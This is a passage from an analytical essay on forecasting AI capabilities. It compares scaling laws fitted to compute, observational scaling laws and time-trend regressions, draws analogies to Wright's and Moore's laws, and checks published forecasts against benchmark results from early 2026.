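OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions. It found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell approximately as a power of compute in models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its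 predictions for four of the other groups were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method required every small model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore predicted how reliably GPT-4 would do things that much weaker models could already do occasionally. It did not predict new abilities, for which Erdil expects extrapolation to fail. The report also includes Hindsight Neglect, a task on which earlier models had become less accurate as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed that trend.

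Others have had trouble repeating such long extrapolations. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) calls the techniques behind OpenAI's predictions unclear. It fitted ordinary power laws to two series of models, and the fitted curves crossed at more than ten times the scale where the actual losses crossed. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports a backtest in which pass-rate forecasts were useful only if the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. That test used one benchmark and one set of models, so a hundredfold is not a general limit, but the result makes OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation look unusual.

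### Why scores can be less predictable than loss

A model can get better at predicting text and still start getting a multiple-choice question wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong answer 2%, with the rest going to text that is not among the choices. It picks the correct answer. A larger model gives the correct answer 6% but the wrong one 7%. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer, but it picks the wrong one and scores zero on the question.

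*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of score matters. The study tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the score followed training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share dropped to about 40% when the score was the probability of the correct answer relative to only the listed choices. Scoring each answer as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The scores ranked in the same order in at least 82% of comparisons across benchmarks, families and statistics.

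A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this may be possible because these probabilities change together as compute grows. Grading on a continuous scale is not enough by itself, since the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, was about as poorly correlated with compute as the relative probabilities it is calculated from.

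*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looked at whole benchmarks instead of single questions. It re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues, who had proposed a simple curve linking loss to task performance. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed such a curve closely. On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

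The text used to measure the loss also mattered. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on web text. When they measured it on computer code, models trained on one of the collections appeared much better. On another task, changing the text reversed which collection looked better.

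Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose and fell as scale increased in one group's results but followed a clean curve in the other's, possibly because the first group had offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group's results because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses. The 39% figure therefore describes one study's tasks and models, not the chance that a new benchmark will be predictable.

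### Predicting accuracy directly

Researchers at Apple replied that much of this unreliability was avoidable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted accuracy directly to compute, using

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ

where *Q* is accuracy. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. On a hypothetical benchmark with an exponent of 0.2, a model that scores 60% would lead the forecaster to expect about 71% from one with 6.7 times the compute.

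They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, they kept to 20 tokens per parameter, fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The mean absolute error was 2.0 percentage points in one comparison and 1.5 in another. On individual benchmarks, it ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

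Krajewski and colleagues also tried the usual method of predicting loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. Its mean error was between 4 and 5 points. They blame errors that compound from one stage to the next. That is plausible, but the two-stage curves also fitted the smaller runs less closely on average, so their choice of curves may be partly responsible.

Differences in study design explain much of the apparent contradiction between these results and the earlier ones. Schaeffer and colleagues studied single questions, while Krajewski and colleagues averaged over whole benchmarks, where unexpected gains and losses partly cancel. Lourie and colleagues had to use models that others had trained, and they included tasks on which small models did no better than chance. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with the same recipe and chose twelve popular benchmarks. They also excluded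 from the fit any run that scored less than five points above chance, which removes the range where sudden improvements begin.

The Apple experiments confirm one of Lourie and colleagues' main points. When Krajewski and colleagues trained their models only on web text, without the code and mathematics in their usual mixture, the models still improved predictably on general questions but did no better than chance on code and mathematics. A curve fitted to one mixture would not have predicted the code and mathematics scores under the other.

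A laboratory that plans to repeat its recipe at a larger scale can therefore probably predict its next model's scores on tasks its current models already do fairly well. At recent growth rates, the compute used for leading models increases 6.7 times in a little over a year. An outsider forecasting five years ahead has to extrapolate over a thousandfold or greater increase in compute, and through changes in data and method that the experiment excluded by design.

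### Laws fitted across public models

Few outsiders can afford 130 training runs. Public models are a cheap alternative, but their developers use different data and methods, so equal compute does not give equal performance. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a way to combine results from these models. It uses benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes trained in much the same way.

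A statistical method called principal component analysis reduced each model's scores to three numbers, which together captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, captured nearly 80% by itself. Call the set of three numbers *S*. Ruan and colleagues then assumed that

*S* = *θ*·log *C* + *ν*

score on a new task = σ(*w*·*S* + *k*)

The values of *θ* and *ν* differ between families and represent how efficiently each family turns compute into capability. The weights *w* and the constant *k* depend on the task but are the same for every family, so all 77 models can help fit the second equation, even those whose developers never disclosed their compute.

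To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, and used it to predict the performance of the other 30. Some of the tasks were ones that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that performance seemed to jump unpredictably at a certain size. When many more models were plotted, the jumps became steep but smooth curves, and models scoring only slightly above chance were often enough to predict where performance would rise. Predictions from training compute alone were much worse. In a separate test on tasks that require a model to act over many steps, the method accurately predicted GPT-4's performance from weaker models.

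They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions for emergent tasks held up. This was a better test than the original split, which divided models by compute rather than release date and so allowed new small models to help predict old large ones.

A forecast of future models also needs the first equation, which tends to understate progress from new techniques because the values of *θ* and *ν* come from existing families. Suppose a new family gets as much capability from 10²⁴ FLOP as the old one got from 3 × 10²⁴. A forecaster who uses the old family's values will in effect count only a third of the new model's compute. This error disappears once the new model has been tested on the standard benchmarks, because *S* then includes the gain, but by that point part of what the forecaster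 wanted to predict has already happened.

The second equation can fail as well. A new training method might improve long programming tasks much more than it improves the standard benchmarks that determine *S*. Ruan and colleagues had to fit separate curves for models that write out their reasoning before answering a mathematics problem and for models that answer immediately. They could predict how much this technique would help stronger models only because they already had results for weaker models that used it. Forecasters have no such results for a technique that does not exist yet, so they cannot fit a curve for it.

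### Reinforcement learning and compute at answer time

All of these laws measure only pretraining compute. After pretraining, reasoning models go through a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. This stage uses compute that 6*ND* leaves out, and it can raise a model's scores without lowering its loss on ordinary text. Two models with identical pretraining can therefore have very different abilities.

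Leaving training after pretraining out of a forecast was a minor omission in 2023. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining, and that later training from human feedback made no difference on average to its multiple-choice scores. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve mathematics and programming directly, so it is no longer safe to assume that later training matters little. Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge that such training can reshape accuracy and may require new terms in their law.

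Researchers have also begun fitting curves to reinforcement learning, using the success rate on held-out problems instead of the loss. Because a success rate may level off well below 100%, the forecaster has to estimate a ceiling as well as a rate of improvement, and the early part of a run gives little evidence about the ceiling.

Compute spent at answer time raises scores in another way. The simplest method is to let a model try the same problem *k* times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Krajewski and colleagues describe the pass rate *Q* on coding problems with

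log(−log *Q*) = log *A* + *α* log *C* + *β* log *k* + *δ* log *C* log *k*

The last term lets the value of extra attempts depend on training compute. In their experiments, models with more training gained more from each doubling of *k*. They fitted the law to smaller models with at most 32 attempts, and its mean error on the remaining results was 2.8 points. Repeated attempts are useful in practice only if someone can tell which one is correct. Programmers can do this by running tests, but a person who asks for legal advice has no such check.

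AI agents can also work on a single task for hours, testing and revising as they go. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, studied 71 research and engineering tasks and ten models. They found that the odds of the score, meaning score/(1 − score), grow roughly as a power of the time spent:

odds at time *t* = odds at time *t*₀ × (*t*/*t*₀)^*κ*

The exponent *κ* depends on the kind of task and on the model's results on other benchmarks. With a *κ* of 0.3, for example, doubling the time would raise a score from 40% to 45%. Two models with the same early score can have different exponents and end with very different scores.

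For one set of tasks, Zheng and colleagues fitted the law to the first eight hours of work and predicted the scores after ten and twelve hours. For the other, they used the first 60% of the allotted time to predict the rest. The typical error over both sets was 2.3 points. Assuming no further progress gave an error of 3.1 points, so the law helped only a little over so short a period. Progress also varied a lot. Average scores kept rising, but the share of models still improving on a given task fell by 35 percentage points between the first and last intervals.

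*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* suggests that including a term for the compute used to answer could make any forecasting method more accurate. The forecaster would then have to predict that compute too. Developers can spend a larger budget on pretraining, reinforcement learning or longer answers, and the system's capability depends on how they divide the budget as well as on its size.

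## Why both methods often draw the same line

As long as compute and algorithms improve at steady rates, a scaling law and a time regression give the same straight line.

### From inputs to a slope

Let *Y* be a measure of performance such as the time horizon, *C* training compute, and *A* the multiplier from better algorithms, so that *AC* is effective compute. Suppose performance follows a power law in effective compute:

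log *Y* = constant + *γ*(log *A* + log *C*)

The exponent *γ* is the return to effective compute. Suppose also that compute and algorithms each improve by a constant percentage a year, so that log *C* rises by *g*_C every year and log *A* by *g*_A. Substituting these gives

log *Y* = constant + *γ*(*g*_C + *g*_A)·*t*

This is a time regression with slope *b* = *γ*(*g*_C + *g*_A). Whitfill and colleagues derive the slope without assuming a power law. For any smooth relation between effective compute and time horizon, the horizon's growth rate at a given moment is the local return to compute times the sum of the two growth rates. Under a power law, that return is constant. If it shrinks as models get larger, the line bends even while both inputs keep growing at the same rates.

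For illustration, let compute grow 4-fold a year, algorithms improve 3-fold and the time horizon grow 3.4-fold, which is about METR's original doubling time of 207 days. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and

*γ* = ln 3.4 / ln 12 = 1.224 / 2.485 ≈ 0.49

Ten times the effective compute therefore gives about three times the time horizon.

A forecaster who uses this exponent but projects only compute will predict that the horizon grows by a factor of 4⁰·⁴⁹, or about 2, each year. A 5-hour horizon would then reach 39 hours after three years, compared with almost 200 in the full calculation. Pimpale and colleagues note that projecting compute within one existing model family has the same fault.

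A forecast can also count algorithms twice. Regressing log horizon on log compute across successive frontier models gives an exponent of ln 3.4 / ln 4, or 0.88. But each later model also had better algorithms, and the regression attributes their contribution to compute.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Growth if only compute is projected | Growth if algorithms are projected too |
|---|---|---|---|
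| Models that differ only in compute | 0.49 | 2.0-fold a year | 3.4-fold a year |
| Frontier models released over several years | 0.88 | 3.4-fold a year | 9.0-fold a year |

Both correct forecasts are 3.4-fold, which matches the time regression. The two forecasts would differ if compute growth changed while algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

Sometimes the match is guaranteed in advance. Forecasters may calculate algorithmic progress from the other quantities by rearranging the slope equation:

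*g*_A = *b*/*γ* − *g*_C

Whitfill and colleagues did this with an exponent of about 0.45, estimated from two model families, and got algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval about 2-fold to 37-fold). Putting the central estimate back into the scaling law, with the same exponent and compute growth, reproduces the time trend exactly. This agreement is not evidence for either forecast, because the trend was used to calculate the estimate.

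It may seem too convenient that algorithms should also improve exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues offer an explanation using a standard economic model of how researchers produce ideas:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−*β*)·*E*^*λ*

Here *E* is the compute spent on experiments, *λ* is the return to those experiments, and a larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If experimental compute grows faster than the increasing difficulty of ideas, algorithmic progress speeds up until the two balance. If it grows more slowly, progress slows until they balance. The growth rate settles at

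*g*_A = (*λ*/*β*)·*g*_E

so steady growth in experimental compute produces steady growth in algorithms. This assumes that compute limits research more than the supply of researchers does, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge is contestable.

### Wright's law and Moore's law

Economists and engineers had found the same relationship in the cost of manufactured goods. In 1936 Theodore Wright studied the cost of building airplanes. The rule now named after him holds that unit cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Moore's law, in the generalised form used in this literature, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each year. If *y* is the logarithm of cost and *x* the logarithm of cumulative production, the two laws are

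Wright: *y* = *y*₀ + *ωx*

Moore: *y* = *y*₀ + *μt*

In 1979 Sahal pointed out that if cumulative production grows exponentially, so that *x* rises by *r* each year, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with *μ* = *ωr*. Cumulative production has the same role as effective compute in the AI calculation.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated *ω*, *r* and *μ* separately for 51 technologies. Four of them show how well the identity holds. The yearly rates are in natural logarithms, so a *μ* of −0.121 is a fall of about 11% a year.

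| Technology | Wright exponent, *ω* | Growth of cumulative production, *r* | *ω* × *r* | Measured trend in cost, *μ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.849 | 0.582 | −0.494 | −0.498 |
| Solar panels | −0.380 | 0.318 | −0.121 | −0.121 |
| Beer | −0.235 | 0.146 | −0.034 | −0.036 |
| Laser diodes | −0.270 | 0.824 | −0.222 | −0.293 |

The match is worst for laser diodes, whose cumulative production grew very unevenly from year to year.

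Several years earlier, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had tested which law forecasts better. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering 10 to 39 years. For each possible starting year, they fitted several formulas to the earlier data and used them to forecast the later costs. Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close behind, though the gap widened slightly over longer periods. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

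One of the formulas, proposed by William Nordhaus, included both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. They call this a sign of overfitting. The formula has to divide the fall in cost between time and cumulative production, which nearly always rose together, so small random variations in the data can change that division greatly. The formula still fits the old data, but its forecast goes wrong if the two variables later grow at slightly different relative rates.

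When Lafond and colleagues repeated the comparison on their 51 technologies, they gave Wright's law the true future production figures, which no forecaster has in practice. Even with this advantage, it beat Moore's law only slightly. When one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Their main addition was a formula for how large the errors should be. For a forecast *τ* years ahead based on *m* yearly changes, the expected squared error of Wright's law is

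*σ*²·(*τ* + (*τ*²/*m*)·*r*_f² / (*r*_p² + *s*²))

where *σ*² is the variance of the yearly surprises in cost. Cumulative production grew at an average rate *r*_p in the past, with variance *s*² from year to year, and will grow at *r*_f in the future. With perfectly steady growth, *s*² is zero and *r*_f equals *r*_p, so the formula reduces to *σ*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), the random-walk error that Farmer and Lafond had derived for a trend in time. Knowing future production is then no help at all. Uneven growth in the past lowers the error because it lets the forecaster see how cost responds when production speeds up or slows down.

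Growth in cumulative production seldom varies enough to make Wright's law forecast differently from a time trend, because one unusual year changes a running total little. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth, in log units, was 0.63 for production but only 0.21 for cumulative production. The compute used for a single training run is not a running total, so it could vary more. Knowing the input might therefore improve forecasts from a scaling law more than it usually improves those from Wright's law, if someone publishes the compute.

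Some studies have found the two laws less evenly matched. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth in which Wright's law performed vastly better than a time trend, and later work in which costs kept falling exponentially although experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. They also warn that falling prices may drive production, rather than the reverse, because a lower price increases demand. The technologies they studied came from published examples of experience curves, which are unlikely to be a representative sample.

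The laws can agree closely and still give an inaccurate forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend methods, describes a 2021 study that compared expert judgement with models based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. All of the methods tended to underestimate how quickly costs would fall.

### Why frontier data cannot separate date from compute

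A forecaster might hope to settle what drives AI progress by putting both variables into one regression:

log *Y* = *a* + *γ* log *C* + *δt*

Here *δ* is the yearly gain that compute does not explain. In the illustrative case, log compute rises by 1.386 a year and log horizon by 1.224, so any pair of values that satisfies

1.386*γ* + *δ* = 1.224

fits the history perfectly. An exponent of 0.49 leaves 0.54 for everything else, mainly algorithms. An exponent of 0.88 leaves nothing, and an exponent of zero gives the whole 1.224 to the passage of time. These three accounts of progress differ completely, but they give the same forecast for as long as compute grows 4-fold a year. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It is why Pimpale and colleagues could fit straight lines almost equally well to compute and to release dates.

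In reality, compute does not follow its trend exactly. Some frontier models use more than the trend implies for their date and some use less, and only these departures help to separate the two effects. The standard error of the estimated exponent is roughly

*s* / (√*n* · *d*)

where *s* is the typical miss of the regression, *n* is the number of models and *d* is the typical departure of log compute from its own trend. Suppose there are 12 frontier models, the regression typically misses their horizons by a factor of 1.5, and their compute typically departs from trend by a factor of 1.65. The standard error is then 0.23. If the estimate happened to come out at 0.49, its 95% interval would run from about 0 to 1, which includes all three accounts.

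Errors in the compute figures add to the problem. Statistical Horizons' *prediction vs causation in regression analysis* explains that measurement error in a predictor biases its estimated coefficient and is likely to weaken its predictive power. If outsiders' errors in estimating compute are about as large as the real departures from trend, half of the apparent variation in compute around its trend is noise, and the estimated exponent will on average be half the true one, about 0.25 instead of 0.49. The regression attributes the difference to time, raising *δ* from 0.54 to 0.88. Release dates contain almost no measurement error, so time would appear to matter more than it does.

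In AI, causation may also run from capability to compute. A developer whose last model did unusually well can raise more money and buy more compute for the next one. If that model also does well, the cause may be the extra compute or the same talented researchers. In a regression on the frontier record, the researchers' contribution would appear as an effect of compute.

Models of different sizes within one family provide better evidence. If the developer released them together, they share the same date and algorithms, so differences in score reflect the return to compute. Whitfill and colleagues derived their exponent of 0.45 from two such families. This comparison can still underestimate the return, because a developer may train a small model partly on the outputs of a larger one in the family. The small model then benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total.

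Researchers can also hold compute fixed and train one model with an old method and another with a new one. The difference in their scores measures the algorithmic gain directly. Ideally they would repeat this at several compute budgets, because an improvement that helps small models may help large ones more, less or not at all. Laboratories have the models needed for such comparisons, but outsiders mostly have the record of frontier models, in which compute and methods improve together.

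### When leaving out a cause improves the forecast

We can make some forecasts without settling these questions. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) argues that researchers in many fields wrongly assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. Including a real cause in a model can make its predictions worse, because the forecaster has to estimate the cause's effect from limited data.

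*Chapter 6 Prediction*, from an online statistics text, illustrates this with simulated data. The model containing all the true causes had a mean squared error of 78.4 on the data used to fit it, compared with 79.4 for an incomplete model. On new data, the incomplete model had the lower error, 82.9 compared with 83.7. The chapter lists Shmueli's conditions under which the incomplete model tends to predict better, including very noisy data, small omitted effects, small samples and highly correlated predictors. Compute probably has a large effect, but a record of a dozen frontier models is a small sample with highly correlated predictors, and it may also be very noisy.

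A forecaster who predicts from a cause must also forecast the cause's future value, a difficulty that Shmueli's conditions don't cover. *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models* (Ashley, 1983) works out when such a forecast is too poor to use. The argument is short if we assume the forecaster already knows the trend and the exponent.

Let *x* be the amount by which future log compute departs from its extended trend. The departure averages zero and has variance *V*. The log of the horizon is then

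log *Y* = trend + *γx* + *ε*

where *ε* includes all other surprises, with variance *σ*², and is unrelated to compute. A time regression in effect assumes that *x* is zero. Its error is *γx* + *ε*, with an expected square of

*γ*²*V* + *σ*²

A scaling-law forecaster instead uses a prediction *x̂*. The error is now *γ*(*x* − *x̂*) + *ε*. If *M* is the mean squared error of the compute forecast, the expected square is

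*γ*²*M* + *σ*²

The scaling law is therefore better only if *M* is smaller than *V*. The exponent affects how much better one method is, but not which one is better. Even if compute strongly affects performance, a forecaster should leave it out when the available forecast of compute has a larger error than the trend does.

Suppose that, two years ahead, actual compute typically differs from its trend by a factor of 2, and all other surprises typically change the horizon by a factor of 1.5. With an exponent of 0.49, the time regression typically misses the horizon by a factor of 1.7. An analyst whose compute forecast is typically off by a factor of 2.5 would miss the horizon by a factor of 1.8, while one whose compute forecast is typically off by only 1.3 would miss it by 1.5. Even very good information about compute improves this forecast only modestly, because most of the remaining error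 comes from the other surprises. The benefit would be far larger if compute were likely to depart from its trend by a factor of 10.

The threshold is stricter than *M* < *V* because the forecaster also has to estimate *γ*. *A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (Allen, 1984) reports that in Ashley's tests, it was doubtful that including a variable helped whenever *M*/*V* exceeded about 0.7. Allen also notes that time, unlike most explanatory variables, can be forecast perfectly.

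Allen's own example is a cranberry growers' cooperative in Massachusetts that wanted to forecast its harvest so it could lease enough storage bins. He used 48 years of yields and a simple model with a time trend and adjustments for new irrigation and harvesting methods. Its mean squared error was 57.3. Adding the actual December and February temperatures lowered the error to 48.9, so the weather helped explain the harvest. But a forecaster working in early December has to predict those temperatures. When Allen put predicted temperatures into the model, the error rose to 62.1, which was worse than ignoring the weather.

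The temperature forecasts for December and February both narrowly passed Ashley's basic test, with ratios of 0.94 and 0.91, but passing does not guarantee an improvement. These errors come from the years used to fit the models, although Allen adds that forecasts for 1980 to 1983 confirmed the results.

Ashley found that macroeconomic forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead commonly had a larger mean squared error than the variance of the quantity they predicted, with a few notable exceptions. Forecasts of AI compute could have the same weakness because they depend partly on investment and chip supply. However, orders already placed for chips and data centres give an analyst some information about the next year or two. Testing this would require comparing the errors of past compute forecasts, made at different distances, with those of a simple trend in compute.

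The result also depends on using the compute forecast without adjustment. A forecaster can instead give it partial weight, for example by assuming that compute will depart from trend by only a third as much as the analyst predicts. With the right weight, using even a poor forecast is no worse on average than ignoring it. This is consistent with Ashley's abstract, where Ashley attributes part of the problem to putting forecasts directly into the model. But finding the right weight again requires a record of past forecasts, and a badly estimated weight can reintroduce the error.

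Secrecy about training compute adds another source of error. If the compute figure for the latest model is wrong, the projection starts from the wrong point. This secrecy led Pimpale and colleagues to use only release dates in their final forecasts.

Another reason to leave out causes is that they can change, as Hendry and Mizon (1999) argue in *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*. They imagine an economy in which the exchange rate alone determines national income until the interest rate takes over without the forecaster noticing. A model based on the exchange rate then keeps using a relationship that no longer exists. A forecaster who predicts that income will stay at its latest level can have less bias, even though last year's income has no effect on this year's. They write that when a model is incomplete and the process it describes can change, nobody can prove that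 causal variables will forecast better than non-causal ones.

The move from pretraining towards reinforcement learning was a change of this kind. A forecaster who restarted the trend from each new model would have included the gain in the forecast as soon as somebody measured it.

Hendry and Mizon suggest that governments choosing policies take a purely statistical forecast as a baseline and add a causal model's estimate of the effect of a known policy change, rather than rely on whichever model forecasts best. The statistical forecast is the same before and after a finance minister announces a major change in policy, so it misses any effect of the change. A causal model that forecasts poorly may still estimate that effect well, because its forecasts may have failed for unrelated reasons.

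The same correction is easy to make for AI. Suppose a forecaster learns that the next frontier model will have half the training compute that the trend implies, with no change in algorithms. The forecaster can take the horizon from the time regression and multiply it by 2⁻⁰·⁴⁹, which lowers it by about 29%. This requires an exponent estimated from models that differ only in compute. Using the 0.88 from the frontier record would lower the forecast by 46%, which is too much because that exponent also includes algorithmic progress, which the next model will still have.

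## What backtests of the two methods show

A backtest fits a forecasting method to early data and then scores its predictions of later data. Pimpale and colleagues used the same backtest to compare release date and training compute as predictors, which nobody else seems to have done for language models. Compute was better at predicting individual models' scores, while release date was mostly better at predicting the scores of the best models, though the evidence for the release date result is limited.

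### Six routes to a benchmark score

The test used 38 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each had a Chatbot Arena rating and scores on the six benchmarks of a public leaderboard: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (a mixed set of hard tasks), MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

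There were six routes to a forecast, from two inputs and three ways of using each. The input was either a release date or a compute figure. A forecast could predict the benchmark score directly from the input with a sigmoid, or it could take the two steps described earlier, through a general measure of capability. That measure was either the Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component of the benchmark scores, which is roughly their average.

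Raw compute can be misleading because developers often train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla results recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. Pimpale and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same loss according to the Chinchilla formula. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. By the corrected formula, a 34-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens would reach the same loss with 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a fifth as much.

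The researchers sorted the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the oldest two and predicted the third, and then to the oldest three and predicted the newest. They measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. An RMSE of 0.10 means a typical error of 10 percentage points, with large errors weighted more.

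| What the method predicted | RMSE from compute | RMSE from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, directly | 0.102 | 0.146 |
| Frontier models, directly | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Frontier models, through the principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Frontier models, through Chatbot Arena ratings | 0.197 | 0.095 |

### Why the ranking reverses

Release date is a poor predictor of any given model's score because developers release large and small models at the same time. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.2 1B came out within about a week of each other in September 2024, but Qwen scored 56% on MMLU-Pro and Llama scored 17%. A regression on release date predicts nearly the same score for both, so even a prediction midway between the two scores misses each by almost 20 points. Training compute distinguishes them easily, since the larger model used over a hundred times as much.

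When the test covers only the best model at each date, most small models drop out, so date no longer has to stand in for size. Date then has an advantage because it reflects better methods as well as more compute, while a formula based on compute alone leaves those methods out. Llama-2-70B-chat, from July 2023, scored 24% on MMLU-Pro. Nine months later, Microsoft's Phi-3-small scored 45% with a quarter of the compute, before any adjustment for extra text. A compute curve fitted to 2023 models would have predicted far too low a score for Phi-3-small.

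The two columns also differ in which models they cover. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as frontier by date if no earlier model scored higher, and as frontier by compute if no model with less compute scored higher. Phi-3-small is on the compute frontier for MMLU-Pro but not on the date frontier, because Llama-3-70B had scored higher, at 52%, a few days before Phi-3-small came out. The tests of the compute routes therefore include some small, unusually efficient models that the tests of the date routes leave out.

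Forecasts based on date improved a lot when they predicted a general measure of capability first and then converted it to a score, probably because there are so few frontier models. The direct method has to fit the whole sigmoid to a handful of record scores, while the two-step methods fit the sigmoid to all the models and use the records only to fit a straight line.

Forecasts from compute did very badly when they used Chatbot Arena ratings as an intermediate step. People's votes there depend on how developers tune a model for conversation, which has little to do with compute. Google's Gemma-2-2B has a higher rating than Llama-2-70B-chat, although it used about one thirty-fifth of the compute and scores almost the same on MMLU-Pro. Dolly, a model from 2023, may have made the forecasts worse. Its rating is 822, and no other model in the test is below 988. It used the least compute of any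 model in the oldest group, so it counts as a frontier model by compute and pulls down the low end of the fitted line. It doesn't count as one by date, because an earlier model in the data set has a higher rating.

### How few results the ranking rests on

Pimpale and colleagues warn that the errors in their frontier test are noisy because it has few data points. In their published table of scores, only four models after the oldest group set a new record by date on MMLU-Pro. On MuSR, no later model beat the score that a DeepSeek model had set by January 2024, so that benchmark contributes at most one test result. Models set about 16 new records across all six benchmarks, and Llama-3-70B set four of them.

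The paper gives no intervals for the differences between routes. If the 16 errors were independent, each RMSE would have a standard error of about 18% of its value. The gap between 0.082 and 0.105 would then be about one standard error, too small to show that one route predicts better than the other. The gap between 0.095 and 0.197 would be about two and a half standard errors, which looks real, but it mostly shows that compute predicts Chatbot Arena ratings poorly. These estimates are rough because the errors are not independent.

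The test also covers a short period. The models came out between spring 2023 and September 2024, and some test windows lasted only two months. Over such a short time, even a forecast that the current record will stand does fairly well. On the same table of scores, it misses new records by roughly 6 to 10 points on average, depending on how one counts ties and weights the benchmarks. The best of the six routes missed by 8.2. The backtest is therefore weak evidence that any of the routes can forecast the frontier, let alone that one is better than another.

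The test favored compute in two ways. The forecasts from compute used the later models' actual figures, which a real forecaster would have had to predict. Developers had also published figures for these open models' parameters and training text, whereas outsiders often have to guess how much compute was used to train the leading closed models. Forecasts from date still did better in both two-step routes. This is what one would expect if AI methods were improving quickly, but the result comes from open models released before reasoning models changed how developers train.

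### The forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published their forecasts based on release dates, so the results a year later are a fairer test than any backtest. They made separate forecasts for the best set-ups on public leaderboards and for a simple set-up, which gave the model a command line, a Python shell and a file editor for at most 50 messages. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems on SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up and 62% in the best one.

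The table's results for the best set-ups and for RE-Bench come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which records the top scores at the end of 2025. Cybench is a set of professional cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench is a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, on which a score of 1 equals a human expert's result.

| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Result | Error |
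|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple set-up | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, best set-up | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Cybench, simple set-up | 55% | no matching result | – |
| Cybench, best set-up | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The result for the simple set-up comes from a run by SWE-bench's maintainers in February 2026. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, values this run because the scores do not come from the laboratories. SWE-bench gives each model only a command line and a basic loop in which it acts and reads the result. This is even simpler than the set-up in the forecast. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, which was already out in January, as the best model at 76.8%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 75.6%.

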